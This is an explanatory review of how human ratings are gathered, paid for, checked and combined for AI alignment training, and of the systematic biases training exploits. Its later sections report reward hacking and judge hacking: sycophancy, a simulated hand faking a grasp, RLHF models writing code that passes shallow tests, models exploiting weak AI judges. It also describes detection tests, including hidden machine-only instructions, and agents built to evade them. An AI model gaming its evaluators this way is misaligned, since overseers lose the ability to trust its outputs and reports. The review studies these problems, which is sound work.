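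The UK's AI Security Institute asks in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda whether alignment training improves when developers give less weight to a rater's less confident choices, or to raters whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy.

Stiennon and colleagues had raters give their confidence on a nine-point scale. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but leaving out the low-confidence labels made it worse. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with others did not help either. This suggests giving doubtful labels a small weight instead of throwing them away.

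When training a reward model, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues multiplied the penalty for each comparison by one, two or three, depending on how much better the rater thought the chosen answer was. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better answer, rose slightly, from 91.5% to 92.7%. Strength of preference differs from confidence, since a rater can be certain that one answer is slightly better. But the two probably go together, because people in the three-day retest repeated their strong preferences more reliably.

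### More raters or more items

Money spent on another label for the same item could instead pay for a label on a new item. Suppose a developer wants to find the more accurate of two classifiers, programs that sort items into two categories. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that, with a large enough budget, labelling as many items as possible once each gives the best chance of picking the more accurate classifier.

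When a developer has a fixed labelling budget and wants to know which of two classifiers is better, collecting one label per item generally works better than taking a majority of three labels on a third as many items. A rough calculation shows why. If each label is right with probability q, the better classifier's expected lead on the test is 2q − 1 times its true lead. With q = 0.7, that factor is 0.40. A majority of three is right 78% of the time, which raises the factor to 0.57, or 1.42 times as much. But using a third as many items multiplies the random variation in the measured lead by √3, or about 1.73. The variation grows more than the expected lead for every q above 0.5. The result can fail if label errors favour the worse classifier or if new items are expensive to find.

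*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports the same advice with real ratings. Studies that rated each document once ranked the competing systems more consistently than studies that rated half as many documents twice.

The advice changes when the developer wants to know how opinions divide. Votes of three to two and five to zero produce the same majority label, and a single vote can't show the difference. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated ratings based on five real datasets, covering subjects such as offensive language and chatbot safety, and tested how many labels it takes to compare two models reliably. For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one measure, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten raters per item. Measures that compare the full spread of responses benefited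 most from extra raters. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item for one measure on the chatbot safety data rose from 40 to 100 when the simulation accounted for each rater's habits across items.

One label per item is often enough for training a reward model, because the model averages over similar items. Suppose people would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time if they made no slips, but raters record the wrong choice 20% of the time. The recorded labels will then favor A 74% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this shrinks the gap between the two answers' scores from 2.2 to 1.0, but A still scores higher. Stiennon and colleagues knew that three labels per comparison would be more accurate, but they usually collected one because they wanted as many comparisons as possible.

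Second labels become more valuable as raters make more mistakes. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) recommends labelling many items once if the raters' quality is above a threshold. In the experiments of *ActiveLab* (2023), relabelling appeared vital when more than 20% of labels were wrong. If errors are independent, an agreement rate of 73% implies an error rate of about 16%. Preference data may therefore be close to the 20% threshold, though the threshold could differ for reward models.

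A developer can also decide item by item how many labels to collect. One strategy in *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) is to keep collecting labels for an item until confidence in the combined answer is high enough, up to a fixed maximum. For example, suppose raters are right 70% of the time and the developer stops as soon as one answer is two votes ahead, with no maximum. The result is right 84% of the time, about the same as with a majority of five, but takes an average of only 3.4 labels per item.

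### Disagreement about values

All of these methods assume that one answer is right. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this may not be true. A user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and one reply offers comfort through the user's faith while another offers secular comfort. People can prefer either reply without making a mistake.

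Suppose 60% of people prefer a secular reply to a religious one. A majority of 25 raters will choose the secular reply 85% of the time, and adding raters makes that outcome more likely. If raters split the same way on many questions, the Dawid-Skene method will estimate that the religious raters are less accurate. A single reward model will score secular replies higher, and a policy trained on it may give them to everyone. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research showing that majority voting can under-represent social groups, and other work that treats the choice of how to combine preferences as an ethical decision.

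To study such differences, Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It records which rater made each choice and includes, for each country, a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divide on a single prompt.

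The team also surveyed 15,000 people in the same countries about their preferences among replies written to express different values. These preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their replies matched only 41% of people's preferences, because nearly all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression.

If all the answers in a comparison express the same values, raters with different values can't show it. When models produced four answers in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. High agreement between raters may therefore mean only that the answers were too similar.

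It is hard to tell from one answer whether a rater has different values or made an error. If someone picks the religious reply by accident, that choice should predict little about their other answers, while a religious person will probably make similar choices elsewhere. The typical rater in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, which is enough to look for such patterns. A consistent pattern doesn't prove a difference in values, since a person who believes a popular myth will also be consistently wrong. But raters explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons, and an explanation can show whether a choice depends on a factual mistake.

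Filtering out items on which raters disagree removes both random disagreement and disagreement over values. Wang, Zeng and colleagues dropped items with large disagreements because the question might have been too subjective or the raters might have missed something important. That makes sense for a dataset meant to teach general helpfulness, but it also removes some of the questions on which people's values differ most.

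In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell expect some of these differences to last even if people had all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. They suggest that an AI system that recognises a question on which people would still disagree could choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or leave the matter to further human deliberation. A system is more likely to learn to recognise these questions if its training data still shows the disagreement. Keeping each rater's label preserves this information, which can't be recovered from the majority label alone, and still lets developers calculate a majority when they need one.

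## Recruiting, paying and checking raters

Every method of combining ratings assumes that raters read each item and give their honest opinion of it. Whether they do depends on who they are, how they are paid and how their work is checked. Since chatbots became common, it has also depended on whether raters do the work themselves or have a chatbot do it.

### Who supplies the judgements

For two decades, researchers bought small judgements on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), the marketplace Evans and colleagues used for their pilot. Workers earned a few cents at a time for work that computers could not do, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 workers had once signed up. Amazon closed MTurk on 30 September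 2026 with about a month's notice.

Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who works for five labelling platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports median pay of $15 an hour among the 160 US data workers who answered its survey.

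AI companies also hire professionals, largely because a program can test whether code runs but not whether a financial analysis is good. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields.

Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, which supplies raters, advertised rates from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts and claimed an average of $86. Mercor's posting *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 to people with a degree and a few years' experience. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that by October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. A ten-minute comparison costs $2.50 at the median American data worker's rate and about $67 at the attorney's.

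Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). But the work is insecure. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that Mercor ended a project that paid $21 an hour and offered the same workers a very similar one at $16.

Advertised rates also leave out unpaid time. In the American survey, 26% of workers spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight without pay averages about $11.80 an hour. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, workers at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, said that training and meetings were mostly unpaid. One put their true rate at about $4 an hour, and another at under $5.

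### How the terms of work affect quality

Paying per task rewards speed. If a comparison pays $2 and takes ten minutes to do properly, a careful rater earns $12 an hour, while one who skims both answers in three minutes earns $40. Raising the pay to $4 doubles both figures and leaves skimming just as attractive. This fits a 2009 experiment on MTurk by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, in which higher pay led people to do more tasks but not to do them more accurately.

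Hourly pay removes this incentive, but employers often add a time limit. More than half of the surveyed American workers who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. These are workers' own reports, gathered for a union campaign, and nobody compared the labels the workers produced with and without the limits. But people in the 2018 Fermi task were considerably more accurate when they had minutes instead of seconds, so a limit that is too short probably makes raters less accurate on questions that need working out.

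Unclear criteria cause a different problem by making raters guess what the developer wants. 凤凰网 tells the story of a writer, under the pseudonym "Katya", who worked for Mercor on a project with several hundred others. Nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for. The project stopped after two days and was then cancelled. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with a training call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She accepted and, afraid of losing this job too, rated chatbot conversations until she had to sleep. Her judgements of whether a chatbot's tone was suitable presumably got worse as the night went on.

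### Checks on the work

Applicants take **screening tests** before any paid labelling. For Mercor's generalist job, they send a CV, talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and complete a short paid assessment. Crowd platforms let researchers select people by their record instead, for example by requiring that earlier employers approved at least 98% of their work. However, the person using an account may not have earned its record. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell MTurk worker accounts.

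**Items with known answers**, mixed in with the ordinary ones, test whether a rater stays accurate after being hired. Suppose there are 20 such items with two options each, and a rater must get at least 15 right to pass. A rater who is right 85% of the time has a 93% chance of passing, one who is right 60% of the time has a 13% chance, and one who guesses has about a 2% chance. The test therefore catches guessing better than it catches mediocre work. It also measures accuracy only on questions with undisputed answers, which tend to be easier.

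**Attention checks** are items that anyone who reads them will get right, such as an instruction to tick "disagree". *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed them to catch careless or confused people. Language models pass them because they read every word.

**Repeated items** measure a rater's consistency, but honest raters are often inconsistent. In the retest described earlier, participants made the same choice only 68% of the time after three days. If a developer repeats 25 comparisons, someone guessing at random will match 17 or more of their earlier choices about 5% of the time, and a typical honest rater only a little more than half the time. Repeated items also won't catch a rater who always picks the longer answer, because that rater will be perfectly consistent.

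In an **audit**, a second person redoes or reviews a sample of the work. Whether audits deter skimming depends on the penalty for being caught. Suppose a reviewer checks 10% of tasks at random and always recognises a skimmed one. If the only penalty is losing the payment for that task, the skimmer in the example still earns $36 an hour. If the penalty is dismissal, a skimmer who does 20 tasks in an hour has only a 12% chance of getting through the hour without being caught.

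Harsh penalties also fall on honest workers. Kauffman, who helped to run a workers' organisation on MTurk, describes mass rejections of completed work and faulty algorithms that suspended accounts. When criteria are vague, a reviewer may reject a careful judgement because they would have judged differently. Raters are then safest predicting the reviewer's opinion, so the developer pays many raters but collects imitations of a few reviewers' opinions.

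### Paying for accuracy

A developer can reward accuracy more directly by asking raters for a probability and paying them according to how close it is to the truth, but an obvious payment rule encourages them to exaggerate. Suppose a rater thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true, and the pay is $1 minus the distance between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Saying 70% earns 70 cents if the claim is true and 30 cents if it is false, an average of 58 cents, while saying 100% earns an average of 70 cents.

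Squaring the distance fixes this. The quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 as a way to score weather forecasts, pays

1 − (x − r)²

where r is the stated probability and x is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the rater's real belief is p, the expected pay is

E(r) = p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²]

Its slope with respect to r is

2p(1 − r) − 2(1 − p)r = 2(p − r)

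The slope is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p, so expected pay is highest when r = p. The formula can also be rearranged as

E(r) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The last term is the average amount a rater loses by misreporting. A rater who is 70% confident earns, on average, 79 cents by answering 70%, 70 cents by answering 100%, and 75 cents by answering 50%.

The middle term is the reward for knowledge. A rater who has no idea earns 75 cents by saying 50%. If five minutes of research would make the rater 90% sure, expected pay rises to 91 cents, so the research earns less than $2 an hour. This helps explain why Evans and colleagues struggled to discourage people from answering 50% to everything. A developer can strengthen the incentive by paying nothing for an answer of 50% and multiplying the rest of the payment, but larger rewards also make cheating more tempting.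 The proof also assumes that raters want to maximise their average pay, but someone who badly needs a predictable income may prefer to stay close to 50%.

### When there is no answer key

Payments under the quadratic rule can't be calculated until the true answer is known, and for most training labels nobody knows it. Peer prediction avoids this by paying raters according to how their answers relate to other people's.

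The simplest version pays two raters whenever they agree. This fails if one answer is much more common, since both can say "acceptable" every time without reading anything. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published a rule that removes this incentive. It works as follows for two raters and two labels:

1. Give both raters one item in common, and give each of them another item that the other does not see.
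2. Add $1 if their labels match on the common item.
3. Subtract $1 if the labels on their two separate items match.

Suppose the two labels are equally common, and each rater is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the other. They match on the common item 68% of the time and on the separate items 50% of the time, so each earns an average of 18 cents. If one of them guesses, they match 50% of the time in both cases and earn an average of zero. They also earn zero if both always say "acceptable", because they then match every time in both cases. The rule pays for agreement beyond what chance would produce, which is the numerator of Cohen's kappa. If one rater is honest and the two raters' opinions tend to agree, the other does best by being honest too.

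The rule is vulnerable to collusion. Raters could agree to call an answer good if it has more than 200 words and bad otherwise. If half the answers are that long, their ratings match every time on the common item and half the time on the separate items, so each rater earns 50 cents, nearly three times what honest work pays. The rule also pays little to a rater who notices a subtle mistake that others miss.

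Random pairing makes it hard for raters to coordinate in advance, but two raters who have never met can now each paste the question into the same chatbot and will usually get the same answer.

### Answers secretly written by AI

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues asked MTurk workers to summarise a text. Using a classifier and records of the workers' typing, they estimated that 33% to 46% had used a language model. In later work by the same group, up to 24% of workers used one even after being asked not to, according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025).

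Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, then built an AI agent that fills in surveys without a person and evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. He concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a human (the paper's abstract appears in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?*, 2025).

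That result shows what an agent can do, but not how many people use one. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide the best measurement so far. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took a survey in person, and on several AI agents. Some of the tests turned out to be useless, including ones that more than 16% of real people failed. The team kept five:

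- typing that is too fast or too regular, or involves too few keystrokes
- questions that an AI can answer but almost no person can
- two kinds of hidden instruction, in transparent text that only a machine will read
- a commercial tool that scores how human a visitor's behaviour looks

They then ran the survey on seven online platforms.

| Source of participants | Failed at least one of the five tests |
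|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Some of these failures are false alarms. If the tests catch every AI and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, the real share of AI answers is about 4% on Prolific and 40% on MTurk. People who look things up or paste text may also fail, so even these figures could be too high.

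Other estimates differ widely. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk, though both groups had approval rates above 98%. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found likely AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and in around 16% of 400 responses from MTurk.

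This is partly because the studies counted different things. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who get help from a chatbot, people who hand a survey link to an agent, and agents that maintain accounts on a platform without human involvement. Xu and Malkin collected their data in summer 2025, before agents were widely available, and counted people who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, or who admitted using AI. Zhang and colleagues looked for agents and say their tests may miss people who only get some help.

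The dispute also concerns funding and transparency. Westwood, who declined to take part in the study with the lowest figures, has pointed out that Prolific paid for it and has not let outsiders examine its detection tool. Rothschild and colleagues, two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, complain that Westwood has not released his code. Zhang and colleagues have published their data and materials, and their results support the middle position that the problem is serious on some platforms and small on others.

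Fraud by people may still be more common than fraud by bots. Research described by the Association for Psychological Science found that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money.

### Defences

Simple measures to stop participants using AI have had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and flagged none of them for using it. They flagged four of the 50 who weren't asked, but the difference could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk backfired. At least 27.5% of participants probably still used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

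Finishing quickly is no longer a good warning sign, because suspected AI users took longer than other people. A multiple-choice comprehension question worked better than expected, given that chatbots answer it easily. Only 67.4% of the suspected AI users got it right, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin think that people who get a chatbot to write their text may click through the rest without reading.

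Some commercial AI agents refuse to complete surveys. In tests in February 2026, Gemini's browser agent declined every survey, and Claude's declined all 30 that asked for human answers. Perplexity's agent completed seven of those 30, but each time it chose the option saying it could not promise to avoid AI.

A determined person can get past all of these checks. Zhang and colleagues had an expert who knew all their tests build an agent, and the tests never caught it. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while the survey paid $1. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out that this cost is currently the main protection, and that AI is quickly getting cheaper.

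It protects well-paid rating work even less. At $50 an hour, a task that takes 22.5 minutes pays almost $19, three times what the agent cost. Companies that hire professionals can monitor them more closely than survey platforms do, and Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software. Even so, Futurism reported that a Mercor spokeswoman said some contractors had been caught using AI to rate AI outputs.

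Platforms can also check raters' identities. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025) describes checks on phone numbers, public records and location. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect a move towards video, eye tracking and other physical signals, but warn that the people most likely to refuse include undocumented workers and political minorities. Stricter checks could therefore make the remaining raters less representative. An identity check also shows only that a real person holds the account, and that person can still get answers from a chatbot.

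### When a purchased judgement is not human

Developers who buy human ratings can therefore no longer assume that people made them. The figures above come from surveys, and rates in commercial labelling could be higher or lower, but even a moderate share of ratings not made by people would cause problems.

When a rater secretly submits an AI's label, the developer overpays, because it could have bought the same label openly for a cent or two. Worse, hidden AI labels distort the comparison between people and machines. Suppose a model agrees with people 70% of the time, and 30% of the "human" labels secretly come from that model. The measured agreement is then 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 100%, or 79%. The model looks like a better substitute for people than it is, and an audit with fresh labels will miss some of its errors. If the developer sends people only the cases that are difficult for an AI rater,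 some of those cases will come back with an AI's guess.

Hidden AI answers can also distort what a developer learns about people's values. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, ratings of how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI were much higher in responses that failed the tests than in the others. The average rating was significantly higher on MTurk than among people tested in person, but the difference was no longer significant once the team removed the flagged responses. Xu and Malkin found that 29.6% of apparently human answers included a request for drone operators to delete people's data, compared with 11.1% of suspected AI answers.

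Many researchers have no settled way to deal with AI-written answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers said they had noticed AI-written ones. Of those 44, 17 rejected these answers and 6 kept them without any special treatment.

### Consent and ethical review

Both of the main detection studies went through an ethics board. Zhang and colleagues obtained written consent. Xu and Malkin told participants that they would record keystrokes, clicks and IP addresses, and paid everyone, including those they suspected of using AI. Commercial raters usually sign a work contract instead. Katya's contract required a background check and monitoring software but did not state the purpose of her work.

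Some of the work is risky. Workers have sued Scale AI over exposure to traumatic content, saying, for example, that they had to talk to a chatbot about how to poison someone. The company told AFP that it always warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop a task at any time and offers mental-health resources. A review board would ask about such protections before a study began.

The need for a review board depends on whether raters count as research subjects, and researchers disagree about that. The main American regulation, the Common Rule, covers research that the federal government conducts or funds, and defines a human subject as a living person *about whom* a researcher obtains information. On one reading, WebGPT's raters were not subjects, because they supplied information about answers rather than about themselves. A study of how accurately people judge debates clearly does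 have human subjects, because it collects information about the participants.

A developer may collect comparisons to train a reward model, and later analyse the same data to find out which raters are biased or what religious people prefer. Divyansh Kaushik, Zachary Lipton and Alex John London argued in 2022 that this opens a loophole. One team can collect the data as ordinary labour, and another can study the people behind it using a dataset without names, so neither project gets a full review.

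Treating every rater as a research subject would close the loophole but conflict with some quality checks. Research participants can normally withdraw at any time without penalty, while audits deter careless work mainly because raters fear dismissal. A developer could instead ask raters for separate consent to research on their judgements, and let them refuse without losing their jobs.

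## Systematic errors in human judgement and how training exploits them

Suppose raters score each answer by its quality, but add half a point if it sounds confident. Each rater also makes random errors of about one point. Averaging 100 independent ratings shrinks the random error to about a tenth of a point, but the half-point bias remains because every rater shares it. The raters may also agree closely, so measures of agreement would not reveal the bias.

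Training can make this worse. Suppose a model sounds more confident if it drops a useful caveat, and that doing so lowers the answer's quality by 0.3 points but raises its score by 0.2. Reinforcement learning favours the change because it optimises the score. Even if a confident tone doesn't lower quality, the model will probably learn it first if it is easier to learn than getting facts right.

The damage in this example is limited. Once every answer sounds confident, the bonus for confidence cancels out in comparisons and raters' choices depend on quality again. An error in judgement does more harm if training can keep exploiting it, as when raters keep preferring longer answers, or if the feature raters like also hides an answer's mistakes from them.

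Judge hacking is researchers' term for a model learning to win a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces any behaviour that scores well.

### Does it matter if some labels are wrong?

Machine learning can work even when most of the labels are wrong. In 2017, David Rolnick and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, using 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The networks still reached more than 90% accuracy. Random labels spread evenly over the ten digits, so a picture of a 7 is labelled "7" about 11 times and as each other digit about ten times. The network learns the correct label because it is slightly more common than any other.

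But a systematic error can easily overturn that lead. If two of the 101 votes moved from other wrong digits to "1", then "1" would have 12 votes to 11 for "7", and the network would learn to call a 7 a 1.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of mainstream approaches to AI safety, argued in 2022 that raters make systematic errors, so a model that learns human feedback faithfully will learn the errors too. In 2015, Christiano gave the example of a system that predicts which label a person would give a picture. It might label a picture "apple" because the picture shows a note offering the person $100 to say so, whereas a system that had learned what apples look like would not. Both systems would give the same labels to ordinary photographs, so a developer could not tell from ordinary training data which one they had built.

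More optimistic researchers reply that language models learn most of what they know before anyone rates them, and that developers penalise them for drifting far from that starting point, as a model would if it offered raters bribes. OpenAI's summarising project, by Stiennon and colleagues, supports part of this reply. People liked the summaries more after some training against the reward model, but less after a lot of it. The most heavily trained model produced summaries full of triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

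No rater would approve of those summaries, so the fault lay in the reward model, and new human ratings would have exposed it. Errors in the ratings themselves are harder to fix, because new ratings repeat them. A small drift may also be enough to exploit them. In an early OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so it only looked like it was holding the ball. Pretraining may help a model find such tricks, because internet text contains a lot about what persuades people.

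Whether wrong labels matter therefore depends on how regular the mistakes are, and experiments have found several regular ones in ratings of AI outputs.

### Agreement with the person's own views

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is the best-known example. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 15,000 human comparisons of AI answers. They used a language model to describe each answer's features and tested which features predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors.

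In tests on common misconceptions, the reward model used for Claude 2 scored an answer that endorsed the user's mistake above a plain correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation did much better, but for the most difficult misconceptions the answer that endorsed the mistake still scored higher 45% of the time. Human participants also sometimes preferred well-written answers that endorsed a mistake to truthful ones.

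Later work found the same preference in people asking for personal advice. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments, 1,604 participants rated the flattering answers as higher in quality, although those answers made them more certain they were right and less willing to repair a conflict.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. More ratings of the same kind would not have helped, because users were accurately reporting what they liked.

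### Length and fluency

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a preference for them isn't always a mistake. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length accounted for about five percentage points of people's preference for their model's summaries over human-written ones. Their best model still won about 65% of the comparisons after they corrected for length.

The effect of length can be much larger when an AI replaces a human rater. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues asked one GPT-4 model to answer the same questions either briefly or at length. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a popular automated test, was 22.9% with brief answers and 64.3% with long ones. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues showed that rewarding a model only for length during training could reproduce most of the improvement from RLHF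 in their tests.

Confident writing affects how people judge errors as well as which answers they prefer overall. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo (2023) had models write more or less assertive answers and asked people to mark the errors. Assertiveness distorted how many factual errors people thought they saw. Asking raters to check facts separately from style is therefore only a partial remedy.

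### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. In a 2012 review of software that advises doctors, Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

Too much trust also explains some failures to judge AI arguments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies, in which a single AI argues for one answer. The researchers attributed 14% of these mistakes to judges going along with the AI despite having no plausible evidence, and another 11% to inattention. By far the most common problem was that judges failed to get the key evidence out of the AI, so making people more suspicious would prevent only a minority of the mistakes.

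When an AI helps people check an answer, they can also trust it too little, or favour advice that confirms what they already think. A developer who simply tells raters to be sceptical may replace one systematic error with another.

### Wording and order

The way a question is asked can change the answer, as when moral judgements shifted after OpenAI added the word "morally". In 2023, Hritik Bansal and colleagues had some raters score AI answers separately and others compare the same answers in pairs and choose the better one. The two formats implied different preferences 60% of the time. People gave higher scores to denser answers but paid more attention to accuracy when they compared answers directly. A developer who changes only the rating format may train a noticeably different model.

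Psychologists know of many similar effects. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues mention anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls estimates towards it, and satisficing, in which people stop looking once they find something good enough. Adding an irrelevant option can also change how people choose between two others. They write that researchers have rarely applied this work to judgements of open-ended text, so the size of these effects in AI training is mostly unknown.

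The order of answers strongly affects some AI raters. In 2023, Peiyi Wang and colleagues could make a weaker model, Vicuna-13B, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions just by changing which answer the AI rater saw first. AI raters can also favour one side for no obvious reason. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), an AI jury awarded 71.7% of 60 debates to the side opposing the motion, although the researchers had chosen balanced topics. The researchers could not explain the imbalance and did not rely on the jury for their main results.

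Order effects are unusually easy to remove. If a developer shows each pair in both orders, or picks the order at random, a preference for the first answer helps every answer equally. The systematic error becomes random error, which averages out. Biases related to tone and length are harder to remove because tone and length are part of the answer.

### What happens when a model trains against a flawed judge

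The studies so far show that judges have biases, and in 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would exploit them. They compared language models before and after RLHF, giving people three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. People found the models' answers more convincing after RLHF, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems.

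The models had not been told to mislead people, but they had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try. The participants might have done better with more time, but real raters often work under similar time limits.

Most of the newer experiments use an AI judge, so the training can be repeated many times. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems. The judge received the problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer, and its approval was the only reward. The table shows the results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters, after 150 training steps.

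| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Training with the weakest judge destroyed almost all of the model's ability, even as the judge came to approve nearly all of its outputs. A developer who looked only at the reward would have thought the training was a great success.

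The accepted mistakes were often ordinary. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the solution. A hurried person would probably accept it too.

Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers to check whether the models were unable to improve. The larger model gained 5.4 percentage points, so the judge had caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller model made no clear gain, but its score did not fall steeply either, so the judge caused the steep falls in the table.

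Judges that were initially better at telling right from wrong were harder to fool. Over 12 combinations of model and judge, the correlation between this initial ability and the eventual depth of the hacking was −0.69. Twelve combinations were too few to show whether the judge's own ability or its lead over the model matters more.

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) puts more weight on the capability gap between the model and its judge. A Gemini model trained on the approval of a weaker Gemini judge quickly learned to exploit it, and learned faster when the judge was even weaker. Training the model in debate against a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* also reports that a lone adviser's influence on a fixed machine judge became more harmful as the adviser grew more capable. In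 that study, debate did barely better than combining several of the judge's own views of the image, so the opponent may have helped mainly by limiting exploitation of the judge.

None of these 2026 experiments used human judges. People can notice a trick and change their minds, while a fixed AI judge makes the same mistake every time. But a reward model trained once on human ratings is also fixed, so the danger applies to ordinary RLHF too.

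### Mistakes that survive review

Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes and reviewers catch 90 of them. If training removes those 90, the model has improved, but the reviewers catch none of the ten mistakes that remain. A clean review is then only weak evidence that the work is correct.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that if AI agents doing alignment research are trained on human approval, their remaining mistakes would be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Much of that research consists of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a model's behaviour in the real world.

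They give other reasons why AI mistakes may be harder to spot than human ones. An agent might make a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce more work than people can read carefully, and reviewers in a hurry are more prone to automation bias. Some future arguments may be beyond human understanding.

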